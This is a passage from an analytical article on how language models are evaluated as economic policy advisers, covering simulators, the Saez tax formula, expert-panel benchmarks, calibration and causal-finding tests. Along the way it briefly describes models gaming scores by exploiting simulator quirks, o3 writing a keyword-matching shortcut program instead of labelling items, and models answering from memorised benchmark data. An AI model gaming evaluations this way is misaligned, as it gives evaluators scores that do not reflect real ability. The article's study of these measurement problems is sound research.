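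The gains also depend on the part of the simulator that fits the data worst, its predictions of changes in working hours. They come from longer hours, which the language model brought about mainly by choosing lower and less progressive income taxes. On survey data from 2020 to 2024, the household networks' typical error in predicting changes in hours was 94% of the standard deviation of the actual changes, only slightly better than the 100% from predicting the average change for everyone.

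A better fit still wouldn't show that lower taxes cause people to work more. People who work longer also earn more, so a network trained on survey records may learn to associate high incomes with long hours and then respond to a tax cut by adding hours. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that matching the survey patterns doesn't by itself identify cause and effect.

### What a GDP target leaves out

In the pension runs, the language model with look-ahead chose later retirement, which raised hours worked and output, and modestly raised consumption. GDP includes what people produce in those extra years of work, but not the free time they lose or unpaid work such as looking after grandchildren. It also doesn't measure who loses most from the delay. Retiring a year later takes a larger share of retirement from people who die young, and it is harder for people in physical jobs, such as roofers, than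 for people in desk jobs, such as accountants.

Someone who values output highly could still defend later retirement, and a country with an ageing population may need it. But a score based only on GDP leaves out the lost leisure, so we can't use it to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

In Mi and colleagues' other experiments, changing the language model's goal changed its policies. When told to maximise social welfare, it raised income taxes and made them more progressive, the opposite of its choice under the GDP goal. Under the welfare goal, look-ahead raised final-year welfare by 34.40% compared with deciding directly, but lowered GDP by 11.11% and hours worked by 12.39%. The size of the welfare gain means little on its own, because adding a constant to everyone's welfare would change the percentage without changing any decision. When the goal was to build up the pension fund,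 look-ahead raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%. The fund ended 87% larger and GDP 2.47% lower.

A grader who saw only GDP would rate the welfare-maximising policy very poorly, even though the same language model produced it using the same simulator. The runs also end in 2025, eleven years after they start, so they miss most of a pension reform's effects on people who were young when it began.

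### Income tax and the Saez formula

For income tax, economists have a formula that can serve as an answer key. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived the best tax rate on an extra dollar earned at a given income:

tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society puts on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The parameter a describes how incomes are distributed at that level. The elasticity, e, measures how much people's earnings respond when they keep more of each extra dollar.

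With a = 1.5, the best rate is 57% if G is 0.5 and e is 0.25. It is also 57% if G is zero, meaning that society gives no weight to extra income for the rich, and e is 0.5. Two advisers can therefore recommend the same tax rate while disagreeing about both facts and values, as can happen with discount rates.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used this theory to judge a language model acting as a planner, which sets taxes for up to 100 simulated workers. The workers are also language models. Each plays a character, such as a teacher or a restaurant owner, and decides how many hours to work. The planner observes the results, changes the tax rates and gives the workers time to adapt before changing the rates again. Both planner and workers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

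With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% over the actual US rates, while a Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The paper's abstract reports an improvement over Saez solutions, but the Saez schedule did better both in this comparison and in a simpler one with three brackets.

The Saez schedule isn't an independent benchmark, however. With seven brackets, Karten and colleagues couldn't estimate a single elasticity, so they started from the planner's solution, tried changes around it and kept the best. The result shows that the planner missed a nearby improvement, but there could be a much better schedule further away that neither method found.

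The welfare measure also makes the 93% harder to interpret. It divides each worker's utility by that worker's income, which is a strong value judgement in favour of the poor. In the seven-bracket test, it also subtracts a penalty when the language model playing a worker reports that the worker is dissatisfied with the tax system. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a one-bracket mismatch between policy and preference halves a worker's utility. Removing that penalty would double the worker's utility, so a large part of the gain could reflect Llama's predictions of what an entrepreneur or a nurse would say about taxes.

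Language models may not respond to incentives as people do. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people discount future rewards more heavily than real people do and are less averse to losses. A tax schedule that suits simulated workers could therefore be wrong for real ones, particularly if it affects saving or training.

### Present profit against a new technology

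In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) used an existing simulation for teaching business students. The player runs a battery company for eight years. An established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but foreign competition cuts into its sales around the fourth year. A newer technology could grow very fast, but only after several years of research spending that lowers profit in the meantime. The research budget can't cover everything, and spreading it thinly usually achieves nothing.

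The researchers tested 34 language models. Each year, the language model received the company's figures and market news, and returned 14 numbers for prices, sales forecasts and research spending. The overall score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year. The final-year revenue stands in for the company's results after year eight. Any simulation that ends needs a similar measure, because otherwise a language model could score well by running down the company in the last few years.

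OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest. Along with several other language models from late 2024 and early 2025, it beat the average of 249 MBA students. More advanced systems released later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. GPT-5 made high profits from the old technology but often did not fund research into the new one because of its "long lead times".

Whether this was a mistake depends partly on the goal, which the standard instructions didn't state. A manager who cares mainly about profit over eight years could defend GPT-5's approach. Allen and McDonald repeated the test with instructions to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 improved slightly but still did worse than the best earlier language model had with the original instructions, so a misunderstood goal explains only part of its low score. With the new instructions, o3-mini neglected the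 core business and was fired much earlier in the simulation because of its losses.

Contamination was a risk because teaching notes for this simulation are public. When the researchers asked six language models how to win it, four gave detailed and accurate descriptions. After the researchers replaced the names of the company, its products and its customers, none of the six could say anything useful about the renamed version.

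The comparison with students is less controlled, because they had taken a course on the dilemma that the simulation presents and played at home without supervision. The results are also dated, since no language model in the test came out after December 2025. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes a later test, in which language models ran a startup for 500 simulated days. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored above the other models' average on skills that included planning ahead. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, so the long horizon can't be the only difficulty.

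### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments can't safely predict the effects of a new policy from how people behaved under the old one. When policy changes, people's expectations about it change, and so does their behaviour.

A government that unexpectedly offers a tax amnesty, for example, letting people settle old tax debts without a penalty, may collect a lot of money. If it offers one every year, people will stop paying on time and wait for the next. But a simulator built only on data from the first year would show every amnesty raising revenue, so a language model could announce one every year and get an excellent score.

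*Economic World Model* is exposed to this problem because its households follow rules learned from 2014–2018 data that stay fixed while the language model redesigns the tax system. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) suggests that the critique matters less when a policy departs only slightly and briefly from past practice, since people may not notice. A tax reform that raises working hours by 13% over a decade is too large and lasts too long for this exception to apply.

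Economists developed DSGE models largely in response to Lucas's critique. The households in these models plan ahead, so they can react to a new policy rule once they know about it. In Dubey and colleagues' design, however, each of the language model's actions enters the simulator as an unexpected shock. The simulated households may react sensibly to each shock, but they don't learn the pattern behind the language model's decisions, whereas real investors would learn it after a few quarters.

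The simulated workers in Karten and colleagues' study adapt after each tax change, which is an advantage over fixed rules. The researchers also let workers vote for a new planner every year, and say this lessens the problem because the rules then evolve with the economy. But voting changes who sets the taxes without making the workers' expectations more like those of real taxpayers.

Even if nobody's expectations change, a language model can also overfit to a simulator by learning quirks of the program that have no counterpart in the world. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) describes neural networks that learned to imitate simulated economies. Their predictions became far less accurate in conditions they hadn't trained on, such as rare shocks or a new policy regime, and improved when the training included such conditions. A language model that searches hard for high scores is likely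 to push a simulator into those unfamiliar conditions.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes a related objection to business simulations like Allen and McDonald's. The designer has already set the payoff of each choice, so a good result shows skill against a known set of payoffs rather than foresight about an unknown future.

### Testing on other simulators and on past events

Defenders of simulators can reasonably reply that if a language model trains or plans in one simulator and still does well in others it has never used, it can't be relying only on the quirks of the first. Dubey and colleagues plan to run this test and report results for each simulator separately, along with the worst case. They expect training on several simulators to help but say it "cannot remove model misspecification", since all the simulators may share the same mistake.

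The test is stronger when the simulators differ in substance. Holding out Smets–Wouters after training on a closely related model proves little because the two are so similar. Several versions of DICE don't provide independent evidence for the same reason.

Mi and colleagues' paper could be used to build a tougher version of this test. They compared their simulator with a life-cycle model that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999, in which workers and retirees respond to government debt. The comparison covers how each economy reacts to borrowing, but not the language model's choices. In the most extreme scenario, government debt rises early to 180% of GDP and later falls back to 121%.

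| Short-run change from early borrowing | *Economic World Model* | Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.684% | +0.242% |
| Total investment | −2.193% | −1.948% |
| Productive capital | None | −1.475% |
| Output | +0.098% | −0.489% |

Early borrowing raises consumption and lowers investment in both models, but output rises in *Economic World Model* and falls in Gertler's. A language model that used *Economic World Model* to maximise GDP over that period would therefore find early borrowing slightly attractive, but the same advice would score worse in Gertler's economy. Mi and colleagues say that the comparison can't establish which model is correct. A tester could still measure the welfare loss of each recommended policy in both models and give more credit to advice that does tolerably well in both.

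Past events offer only a limited check from outside the simulators. Dubey and colleagues plan to use six COVID-19 scenarios, but the outcomes in that dataset come from another economic model, G-Cubed, so this part of the test compares one simulator with another. Their second source is closer to history because it uses interest-rate surprises that economists have extracted from market movements around European Central Bank announcements. The researchers will score the direction and timing of the language model's response and how well it stabilises the economy, without requiring it to copy what the bank did. This is sensible because the bank may have been wrong, but a simulator still has to estimate what would have happened under a different decision.

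Real episodes also reintroduce contamination, because recent text in a language model's training data describes how the pandemic went. Hiding names and dates helps less here than it did for the battery company, since few other events resemble the spring of 2020.

Economists can also assess past policy without a full simulator. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes work by Barnichon and Mesters, who estimated from historical data how inflation and other goals responded to policy changes and to outside shocks. They then used these responses to calculate how far US monetary policy was from the best available policy, from the gold standard to recent decades, and found little improvement until late in that period. A tester could score a language model's interest-rate advice for the same years in a similar way. The score would depend on the estimated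 responses and on the weights in the loss function, so a language model that gave unemployment more weight than the tester did could lose points for that alone.

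## Expert panels as the standard

To score policies in a simulated economy, someone must first choose a loss function, which sets the goals and their weights. A panel's votes can serve as an answer key without one, because each economist's vote already combines a reading of the evidence with a view of which goals matter. But the votes alone don't show how much each of these influenced the choice.

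In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) ran a large test of this kind. They collected 885 propositions that the Clark Center at the University of Chicago had put to leading academic economists between November 2011 and January 2026, along with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. They then gave the same propositions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Only 38 of the propositions fall under environmental economics, so the test covers general economic judgement more than trade-offs over decades.

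### From votes to an answer key

Each economist picks "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" or "strongly disagree", or gives no opinion. The most common of the five answers counts as correct. A language model scores an exact match if it picks that answer, and a near match if its answer is at most one step away.

Suppose that 2 economists strongly agree with a proposition, 14 agree, 12 are uncertain, 10 disagree and 2 strongly disagree. The key is "agree", although only 35% chose it. "Uncertain" counts as a near match and "disagree" as a miss. If two economists moved from "agree" to "uncertain", the key would become "uncertain", and "disagree" would count as a near match.

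| | Exact match | Near match | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 8.5 out of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 6.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 8.4 |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | not reported | 5.8 |

The first two rows have the highest exact-match rates in the study, and Grok 4.1 has the lowest. The last row compares each economist's vote with the panel's most common answer. Thirteen of the 15 language models matched that answer more often than the economists did. This does not make them better economists than the panel, because people who think for themselves will sometimes disagree with their colleagues, and every such disagreement counts as a mistake under this measure.

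Near matches are easier to get than they seem. A program that always answered "agree" would come within one step of 82% of the individual votes from economists who gave an opinion.

Grok 4.1 scored low partly because it took a side more readily than the economists or GPT-4o did. It answered "uncertain" less than 1% of the time and "disagree" 44% of the time, compared with 21% and 12% for the economists. But when Gürdal and Torul turned the answers into numbers and correlated them with the panel's average vote, Grok 4.1's correlation was 0.66, the same as that of GPT-4o, which had an exact-match rate of 61.4%.

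Language models chose "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, against 13.1% for the economists, and "agree" 59.9% of the time, against 33.3%. They therefore failed to match the economists' answer exactly on nearly every proposition where "strongly agree" won the vote, even if they had the direction right.

Gürdal and Torul suspect that training for neutrality keeps language models from giving strong answers, and they looked for stronger views in the models' reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sample justification for each of the five positions on every proposition. The researchers used numerical representations of the text to measure how close each model's reasons came to each sample, and converted the results into probabilities. This method gave "strongly agree" a probability of 22.3%.

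That figure may reflect the measure more than the language models. Justifications for "agree" and "strongly agree" are likely to use much the same words, yet a sample that is closer by only 0.01, on a similarity scale that runs up to 1, gets 2.7 times the probability. The measure also moves answers across the midpoint. Language models chose one of the two "disagree" options 27.5% of the time, but the measure assigns those options 34.8%.

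### Contested questions

Match rates are lower for propositions published after 2019. Gürdal and Torul traced most of the decline to disagreement among the economists. The language models' average distance from the key rose with the year of the poll, but when they controlled for the spread of the economists' votes and the share who were uncertain, the yearly rise shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. An increase of ten percentage points in "uncertain" votes was associated with about 0.08 of a step more error.

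Their explanation is that language models learn the profession's answer from text and do badly where the texts conflict. This is plausible, but anyone's score would decline somewhat. In the example above, an adviser who had read every relevant paper could reasonably answer "uncertain" and be marked wrong. Pairs of economists also gave the same answer less often on contested propositions, 46.5% of the time on the third of propositions with the least disagreement and 31.2% on the third with the most. For pairs of language models, the rate fell from 79.6% to 61.0%.

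### Memorised answers

The Clark Center publishes its polls online, so a language model may have seen the votes in training. Gürdal and Torul tested for this using the date each model's training data ends. If a model relies on memorized answers, its error should jump for propositions published just after that date.

They ran the test on two older language models because enough propositions came after those models' cutoffs to allow a comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 of a step, which would be unusual by chance (p = 0.028). Claude 3 Haiku's error fell slightly, which chance could easily produce. This doesn't show that Claude 3 Haiku reasons its way to the answers, because the test could have missed a small jump. Propositions from after the cutoff may also be harder, although controlling for disagreement removes most of the trend over time.

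*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) proposes another check for economic forecasts, which varies the prompt to test whether a model's accuracy on years covered by its training data is likely to carry over to new years. This could help with the newest language models, for which few later propositions exist.

The study has other limits. Gürdal and Torul used one prompt, which told each model it was an expert academic economist, and a setting that removes most random variation. They left optional reasoning modes off, although two of the DeepSeek systems reason by default. Someone seeking advice on a hard question might well turn reasoning on. The study also predates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 series, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so its rankings don't cover the systems a minister would probably use now.

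### Stated confidence

Grok 4.1's stated confidence averaged 8.4 out of 10, but its answers matched the panel's 45.2% of the time. Gürdal and Torul call this severe miscalibration. They summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. It was 0.391 for Grok 4.1 and 0.061 for GPT-5.2.

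The economists score 0.218 on the same measure, worse than 13 of the 15 language models, because the most confident economists match the panel less often than moderately confident ones. Some of them may be overconfident, but since the measure counts the majority view as correct, an economist who is sure of a minority view and turns out to be right would raise the error just as much.

The prompt to the language models was also ambiguous, because it requested confidence in the answer rather than the probability that most economists had picked the same one of five options. A language model could give an 80% probability that a policy works and still predict that the panel would split between "agree" and "strongly agree".

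A low calibration error is not enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. If 60% of its answers are right and its confidence is always 60%, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Grok 4's confidence was informative on the most contested third of the economic propositions, where a rise of one point out of ten went with a match rate about 16 percentage points higher. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was less than half a percentage point.

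Language models are also overconfident on tests with firmer answer keys, particularly on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, though they were underconfident on easy tests. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die. When a guess had to fall within a year of the truth, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of success, calculated from official life tables, was 9.6%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports average confidence of 74–82% and accuracy of 65–69% on prediction-market questions.

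Newer systems can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 unpublished questions using the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the result. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105), while five models did worse than honest guessing. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matches the winner's to three decimal places.

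A model's stated confidence can help a user rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, even when the percentages are off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, then attempt 87 of them. When a random success was compared with a random failure, the success had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. Whether this carries over to policy advice is untested.

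### Climate experts

An early comparison used a survey of almost 800 researchers who had published on climate policy. Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024), in *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, gave the same questions to ChatGPT-4 in December 2023. Its answers matched the majority expert view on eight of ten statements about carbon pricing. The experts were divided on the other two, which were about whether carbon pricing reduces regulators' need for information and whether it works badly when people are irrational.

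ChatGPT also gave the top rating to all four criteria for judging a policy (effectiveness, efficiency, equity and feasibility), while only 6.5% of the experts did. Rating every criterion extremely important avoids the trade-off the question was meant to reveal, and an agreement rate for the ten statements would not show this.

Salekpay and colleagues questioned some of the experts' answers. They preferred ChatGPT's view that emissions trading is highly effective to the experts' more moderate rating, citing how such schemes have performed. They also say some experts' answers, particularly in certain disciplines, contradicted objective evidence. Marking ChatGPT wrong for disagreeing with the experts in such cases would penalise it for following the evidence.

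The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offer a more carefully built standard. Their authors label many statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. As *ClimateX* (2023) explains, the label reflects the quantity and quality of the evidence and how far specialists agree. The same team later hid the labels on 300 statements and asked newer language models to guess them. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report these results, where random guessing would score 25%:

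| | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Small language model trained on other labelled statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Program that looks for certain words | 40.7% |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |

The high score with web search may not show much understanding, because the model could have found the IPCC report, where the label is printed after the statement. Lacombe and colleagues read the result as evidence that access to information matters more than longer reasoning. To establish that, they would have to block the IPCC's text, and pages that quote it, from the search results.

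The wording of the statements also reveals part of the answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program to label the statements instead of labelling them one by one. The program chose "high" if a statement contained "very likely", for example, and "medium" if it contained "suggest", and it beat the three non-experts.

Most of the language models overestimated the IPCC's confidence, especially for statements it labelled low or medium confidence. Longer reasoning often made this worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with more, and 41.7% with the maximum. With 300 statements, the first gain could easily be chance, though the later drop is less likely to be. In *ConfidenceBench*, by contrast, GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. The two tests measure different things, since GPT-5 was rating its own answers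 and Gemini was guessing how confident other people were.

In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang compared GPT-family language models with the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models rated statements about climate impacts with more confidence than the IPCC did, and the gap grew when the prompt told them to act as a climate scientist. Tamang calls this overestimating the impacts, but being too sure that a harm will occur is different from expecting a larger harm. The effect of role-play also matters for *Silicon Experts*, where every prompt assigned the role of an economist.

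The third climate comparison used a weaker human standard. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, GPT-4 rated local policies from 1 to 10 on criteria such as health, convenience and community. The human scores came from members of the research team, mostly students, who had read background material on the policies but weren't experts.

The two rankings had 11 policies in common and the same top four, which included safer streets and nature-based projects. The paper describes the overall agreement as decent, but the rank correlation among the other seven is exactly zero. Food rescue programmes, which collect surplus food for people who need it, came fifth in the human ranking and tenth in GPT-4's. Seven policies are too few to show that GPT-4 is unreliable below the top four, but the agreement comes entirely from the top of the list.

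The table of GPT-4's scores also needs checking. It gives a ban on petrol leaf blowers 9 out of 10 for cutting emissions, while the answer quoted in the paper gives it 4 to 5.

### When to defer to a panel

On settled factual questions, a language model that contradicts nearly every specialist is probably wrong, and a grader without specialist knowledge has no better standard than their consensus. If each of 41 experts has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Agreement with such a panel is useful even if the language model only repeats what it has read, since a minister who wants to know whether emissions warm the planet doesn't need an original derivation.

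The argument fails if the experts make the same mistakes. If all 41 rely on the same flawed study, the majority is no more reliable than one of them. Economists trained in the same departments on the same reference models may well overlook the same things. Harvard and Chicago's business school account for 26 of the 179 economists in *Silicon Experts*.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) shows how to test whether experts depart from a reference independently. Ten experts compared 200 pairs of materials, and researchers checked their choices against a numerical score. If two experts each depart from the score on 20% of the pairs, independently, they should disagree with each other on 32%. For 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, disagreement was lower than this calculation predicted, so they tended to depart from the score together. This could mean that they shared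 a bias or that the score missed something they could see. Similarly, if economists all departed from a reference model such as DICE in the same direction, a grader would have to work out whether they shared a bias or the model had missed something.

The same calculation can be applied to the language models. On average, the 15 in *Silicon Experts* matched the panel 58% of the time. If their misses were independent, two models would give the same answer at most 51% of the time, even if every miss landed on the same wrong option. Pairs actually gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, and pairs from different companies did so almost as often. Some of this agreement comes from the models' shared avoidance of "strongly agree". Whatever the cause, asking three chatbots gives much less than three independent opinions.

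Deferring to experts is also a poor rule when they are voting on values. An economist knows more than most people about how a carbon tax affects emissions, but has no special authority on how much a flood in 2126 should matter. Citizens have as strong a claim to vote on questions of value as professors do. Experts who agree on an answer may also hold different values, as with the economists and philosophers who both settled on a discount rate of about 2%.

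Gürdal and Torul used a keyword search to separate propositions about what is from propositions about what should be, and found 134 about what should be. Every language model matched the panel less often on these than on the rest, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. A keyword search is crude, since "should" can introduce a prediction and a question without it can still depend on values. Even so, a low score on those 134 propositions may partly reflect different values, and a grader shouldn't count it as weak economics.

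### Scoring against the whole range of views

A tester can ask a language model to predict the share of experts who chose each answer, instead of checking whether it agrees with the most common vote. *TrustJudge* (2025), which studies language models that grade other systems' answers, explains that two very different distributions can have the same most common score, so keeping only that score discards the distribution's shape and uncertainty.

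The Brier score extends to several options, and *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses it to score predictions of experts' responses. For each question put to an expert, it compares the predicted probability of every option with 1 for the option that is correct and 0 for the others, adds up the squared gaps, and then averages over the questions. If one instead takes a single question, uses each expert's actual vote as the correct option and averages over the whole panel, the score becomes

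Σ (p − q)² + (1 − Σ q²)

where p is the predicted share for an option and q the actual share. The second part measures how much the experts disagree, and no prediction can change it. A tester can therefore use the first part alone, which is zero when the prediction matches the panel exactly.

The table applies this to two panels, and lower scores are better. The split panel is the earlier one, with shares of 5%, 35%, 30%, 25% and 5% from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". On the settled panel, 90% agree, 5% strongly agree and 5% are uncertain.

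| Prediction | Split panel | Settled panel |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 0.58 | 0.015 |
| 5%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% | 0.005 | 0.355 |
| Everyone is uncertain | 0.68 | 1.715 |

Exact matching would give the first two predictions full marks on both panels, because "agree" is the most common answer on each. The distribution score gives a language model credit for predicting that only the first panel is split.

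This version ignores the order of the options. If every expert chooses "agree", a prediction that all of them strongly disagree gets the same score as a prediction that all of them strongly agree. Comparing running totals, counted up from "strongly disagree", fixes this because the first prediction is then wrong at three steps and the second at only one. The tester should also allow for chance. With 40 votes, an observed share of 35% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points as an estimate of the wider profession, so a small gap between the predicted and observed shares is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong.

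Even the full distribution of expert answers can be the wrong target when experts apply systematically different standards. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) examines such disagreement in the scoring of product ideas and warns against treating the pooled scores as a single truth. It compares a language model that imitates the pool with one that imitates a particular expert. For policy questions, a tester could similarly report the views of economists who favour a low discount rate separately from those of economists who favour a high one, and ask the language model to predict each group's answer.

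Predicting experts' views also differs from giving advice. A language model may correctly predict that 30% of economists oppose a policy and still recommend it with good reason. The tester should ask for the prediction and the recommendation separately, and apply the distribution score only to the prediction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) makes a similar separation using nine published experiments on business operations. It checks whether language models reproduce each experiment's main finding and, separately, whether the spread of the models' responses matches that of the human participants.

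A closer match to experts does not always mean a more accurate answer. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had language models forecast company earnings and compared the forecasts with the range of analysts' forecasts. Anchoring the models to the analysts' consensus moved their forecasts closer to that range but further from the earnings that companies later reported. The share of cases in which the models beat the best analyst also fell by 7.4 percentage points.

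A panel can give forecasts as well as votes, so the experts can be checked in the same way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including academic economists, expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters.

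## Measured policy effects and later outcomes as the standard

The experts on a panel can all be wrong, so a tester may prefer to compare advice with the measured effects of policies. Economists estimate these effects by comparing people or places that a policy reached with similar ones it didn't, sometimes in a randomised trial. An answer key built from such studies doesn't require a loss function or a vote. Whether a subsidy raised insurance coverage in a province is a factual question, even if people disagree about whether the subsidy was worth its cost. But the key covers only part of a trade-off, and usually only its first few years.

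### From a published finding to a test question

In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) turned thousands of published findings into questions. They started with 5,006 papers that leading economics or finance journals had published after the US National Bureau of Economic Research circulated them as drafts. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed the cause-and-outcome pairs the paper studied. The researchers kept the pairs that appeared in at least two readings, dropped theoretical papers, and had three other language models score the remaining items for quality. This left 10,490 items from 2,595 papers.

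Each item has a context, a cause, an outcome and a sign. In one item, the context is a field experiment in Jiangxi province, China, the cause is a higher subsidy, and the outcome is the share of people who take up insurance. The sign is the study's result in its authors' preferred analysis: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or mixed effects.

Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, checked 206 items and judged the sign at least mostly right in 97.6% of them. They judged that 86.6% of the items that passed the final filter met all the quality criteria.

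In the simplest task, the model receives the context, cause and outcome and predicts the sign of the effect. Another task adds a finding from a related study in a different setting, as a minister might mention a similar policy abroad. The hardest version gives that related finding a false sign without warning the model.

| | No related finding (economics) | With a related finding | Cases where the two signs differ | Related finding falsified |
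|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Average of 19 language models | 69.0% | 74.7% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| Copying the related sign | – | 70.1% | 0% | 10.0% |

On average, the related findings didn't help. The 19 language models got 75.1% of the same questions right without them. Adding a related finding raised accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% where the two studies agreed and lowered it from 55.8% to 44.3% where they disagreed. Relying on a related study is reasonable, since the signs agreed in 70% of the pairs, but an adviser who weighed the finding against the new setting should do better with it than without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that this is possible by getting 80.6% of the questions right where the studies disagreed.

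Language models did worst when the study had found no significant effect, with 19.2% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 77.6% for increases. This could matter in practice, because an adviser who almost never predicts failure will oversell policies. But part of the low score comes from the answer key. "No significant effect" means that a study couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, not that the effect was zero. If a policy truly raises employment by 1% and the study's standard error is also 1%, the usual test will miss the effect about 83% of the time. A language model that correctly predicted a small increase would then be marked wrong.

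Lee and colleagues also gave three economists ten questions per task. When given a related finding, the economists got 70.0% right, and commercial language models averaged 68.9% on the same questions. The economists did better when the signs differed (47.2% against 36.3%), but worse on economics questions with no related finding (35.6% against 55.8%) and much worse when the related finding was false (23.3% against 50.3%).

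Thirty answers per task are too few to rank economists against language models. The result for false findings is also a doubtful measure of judgement. Someone told that a published study found a decrease has good reason to believe it, and a language model that has memorized the target paper can answer without the related finding.

### Findings on which left and right disagree

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 10,490 items to test whether language models' errors lean in a political direction. Four language models, which didn't see the results, predicted the sign that supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect for every item. For instance, free-market supporters would expect a rise in the minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect employment to hold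 up. An item counted as contested if the models' majority votes for the two views differed.

This produced 1,056 contested items, about 10% of the total. The published finding matched one of the two views in 878 of them, the intervention view in 507 and the market view in 371. Two economics professors reviewed the classification of 126 items and accepted 93.6% and 98.4% of them. They saw the proposed classification and answered yes or no, which is an easier test than classifying the items from scratch.

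Twenty language models then predicted the signs. On average, they were right 70.3% of the time when the finding matched the intervention view and 59.8% when it matched the market view. The gap was 8.5 percentage points for commercial models and 14.2 for open ones. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on findings that matched the intervention view. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and was 3.3 points more accurate on findings that matched the market view. The average gap was largest in healthcare (20.2 points) and almost absent in trade (1.0). When Lee and colleagues matched the two groups of items by topic and difficulty, it shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5.

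The gap isn't enough to show a political bias, because 57.7% of these findings favour the intervention view, and an adviser who has absorbed that pattern from the literature will do better on the more common kind of finding. Suppose the adviser always picks one of the two expected signs, and is right on 70.5% of intervention findings and 59.8% of market findings. The adviser's answers then favour the intervention view 57.7% of the time, the same share as in the findings. When the language models' answers matched either view, they favoured intervention 59.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the literature does. Their errors were also close to balanced, with errors towards the intervention view outnumbering those towards the market view by 2.3% of all errors for commercial models and 7.3% for open ones.

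That defence is little help to a minister whose policy has the effect the market view predicts, because the advice will be wrong about 40% of the time instead of 30%. The literature may also be skewed, since researchers and journals choose which questions to study and which results to publish. A tester should therefore report accuracy separately for the two kinds of finding, as well as the balance of errors.

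### Policies with surprising effects

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* classifies 40 policies by whether a layperson would guess their effect correctly. In one counter-intuitive case, Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because the fine replaced a moral duty with a price. Four language models answered questions about each policy ten times under each of five prompts, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were correct.

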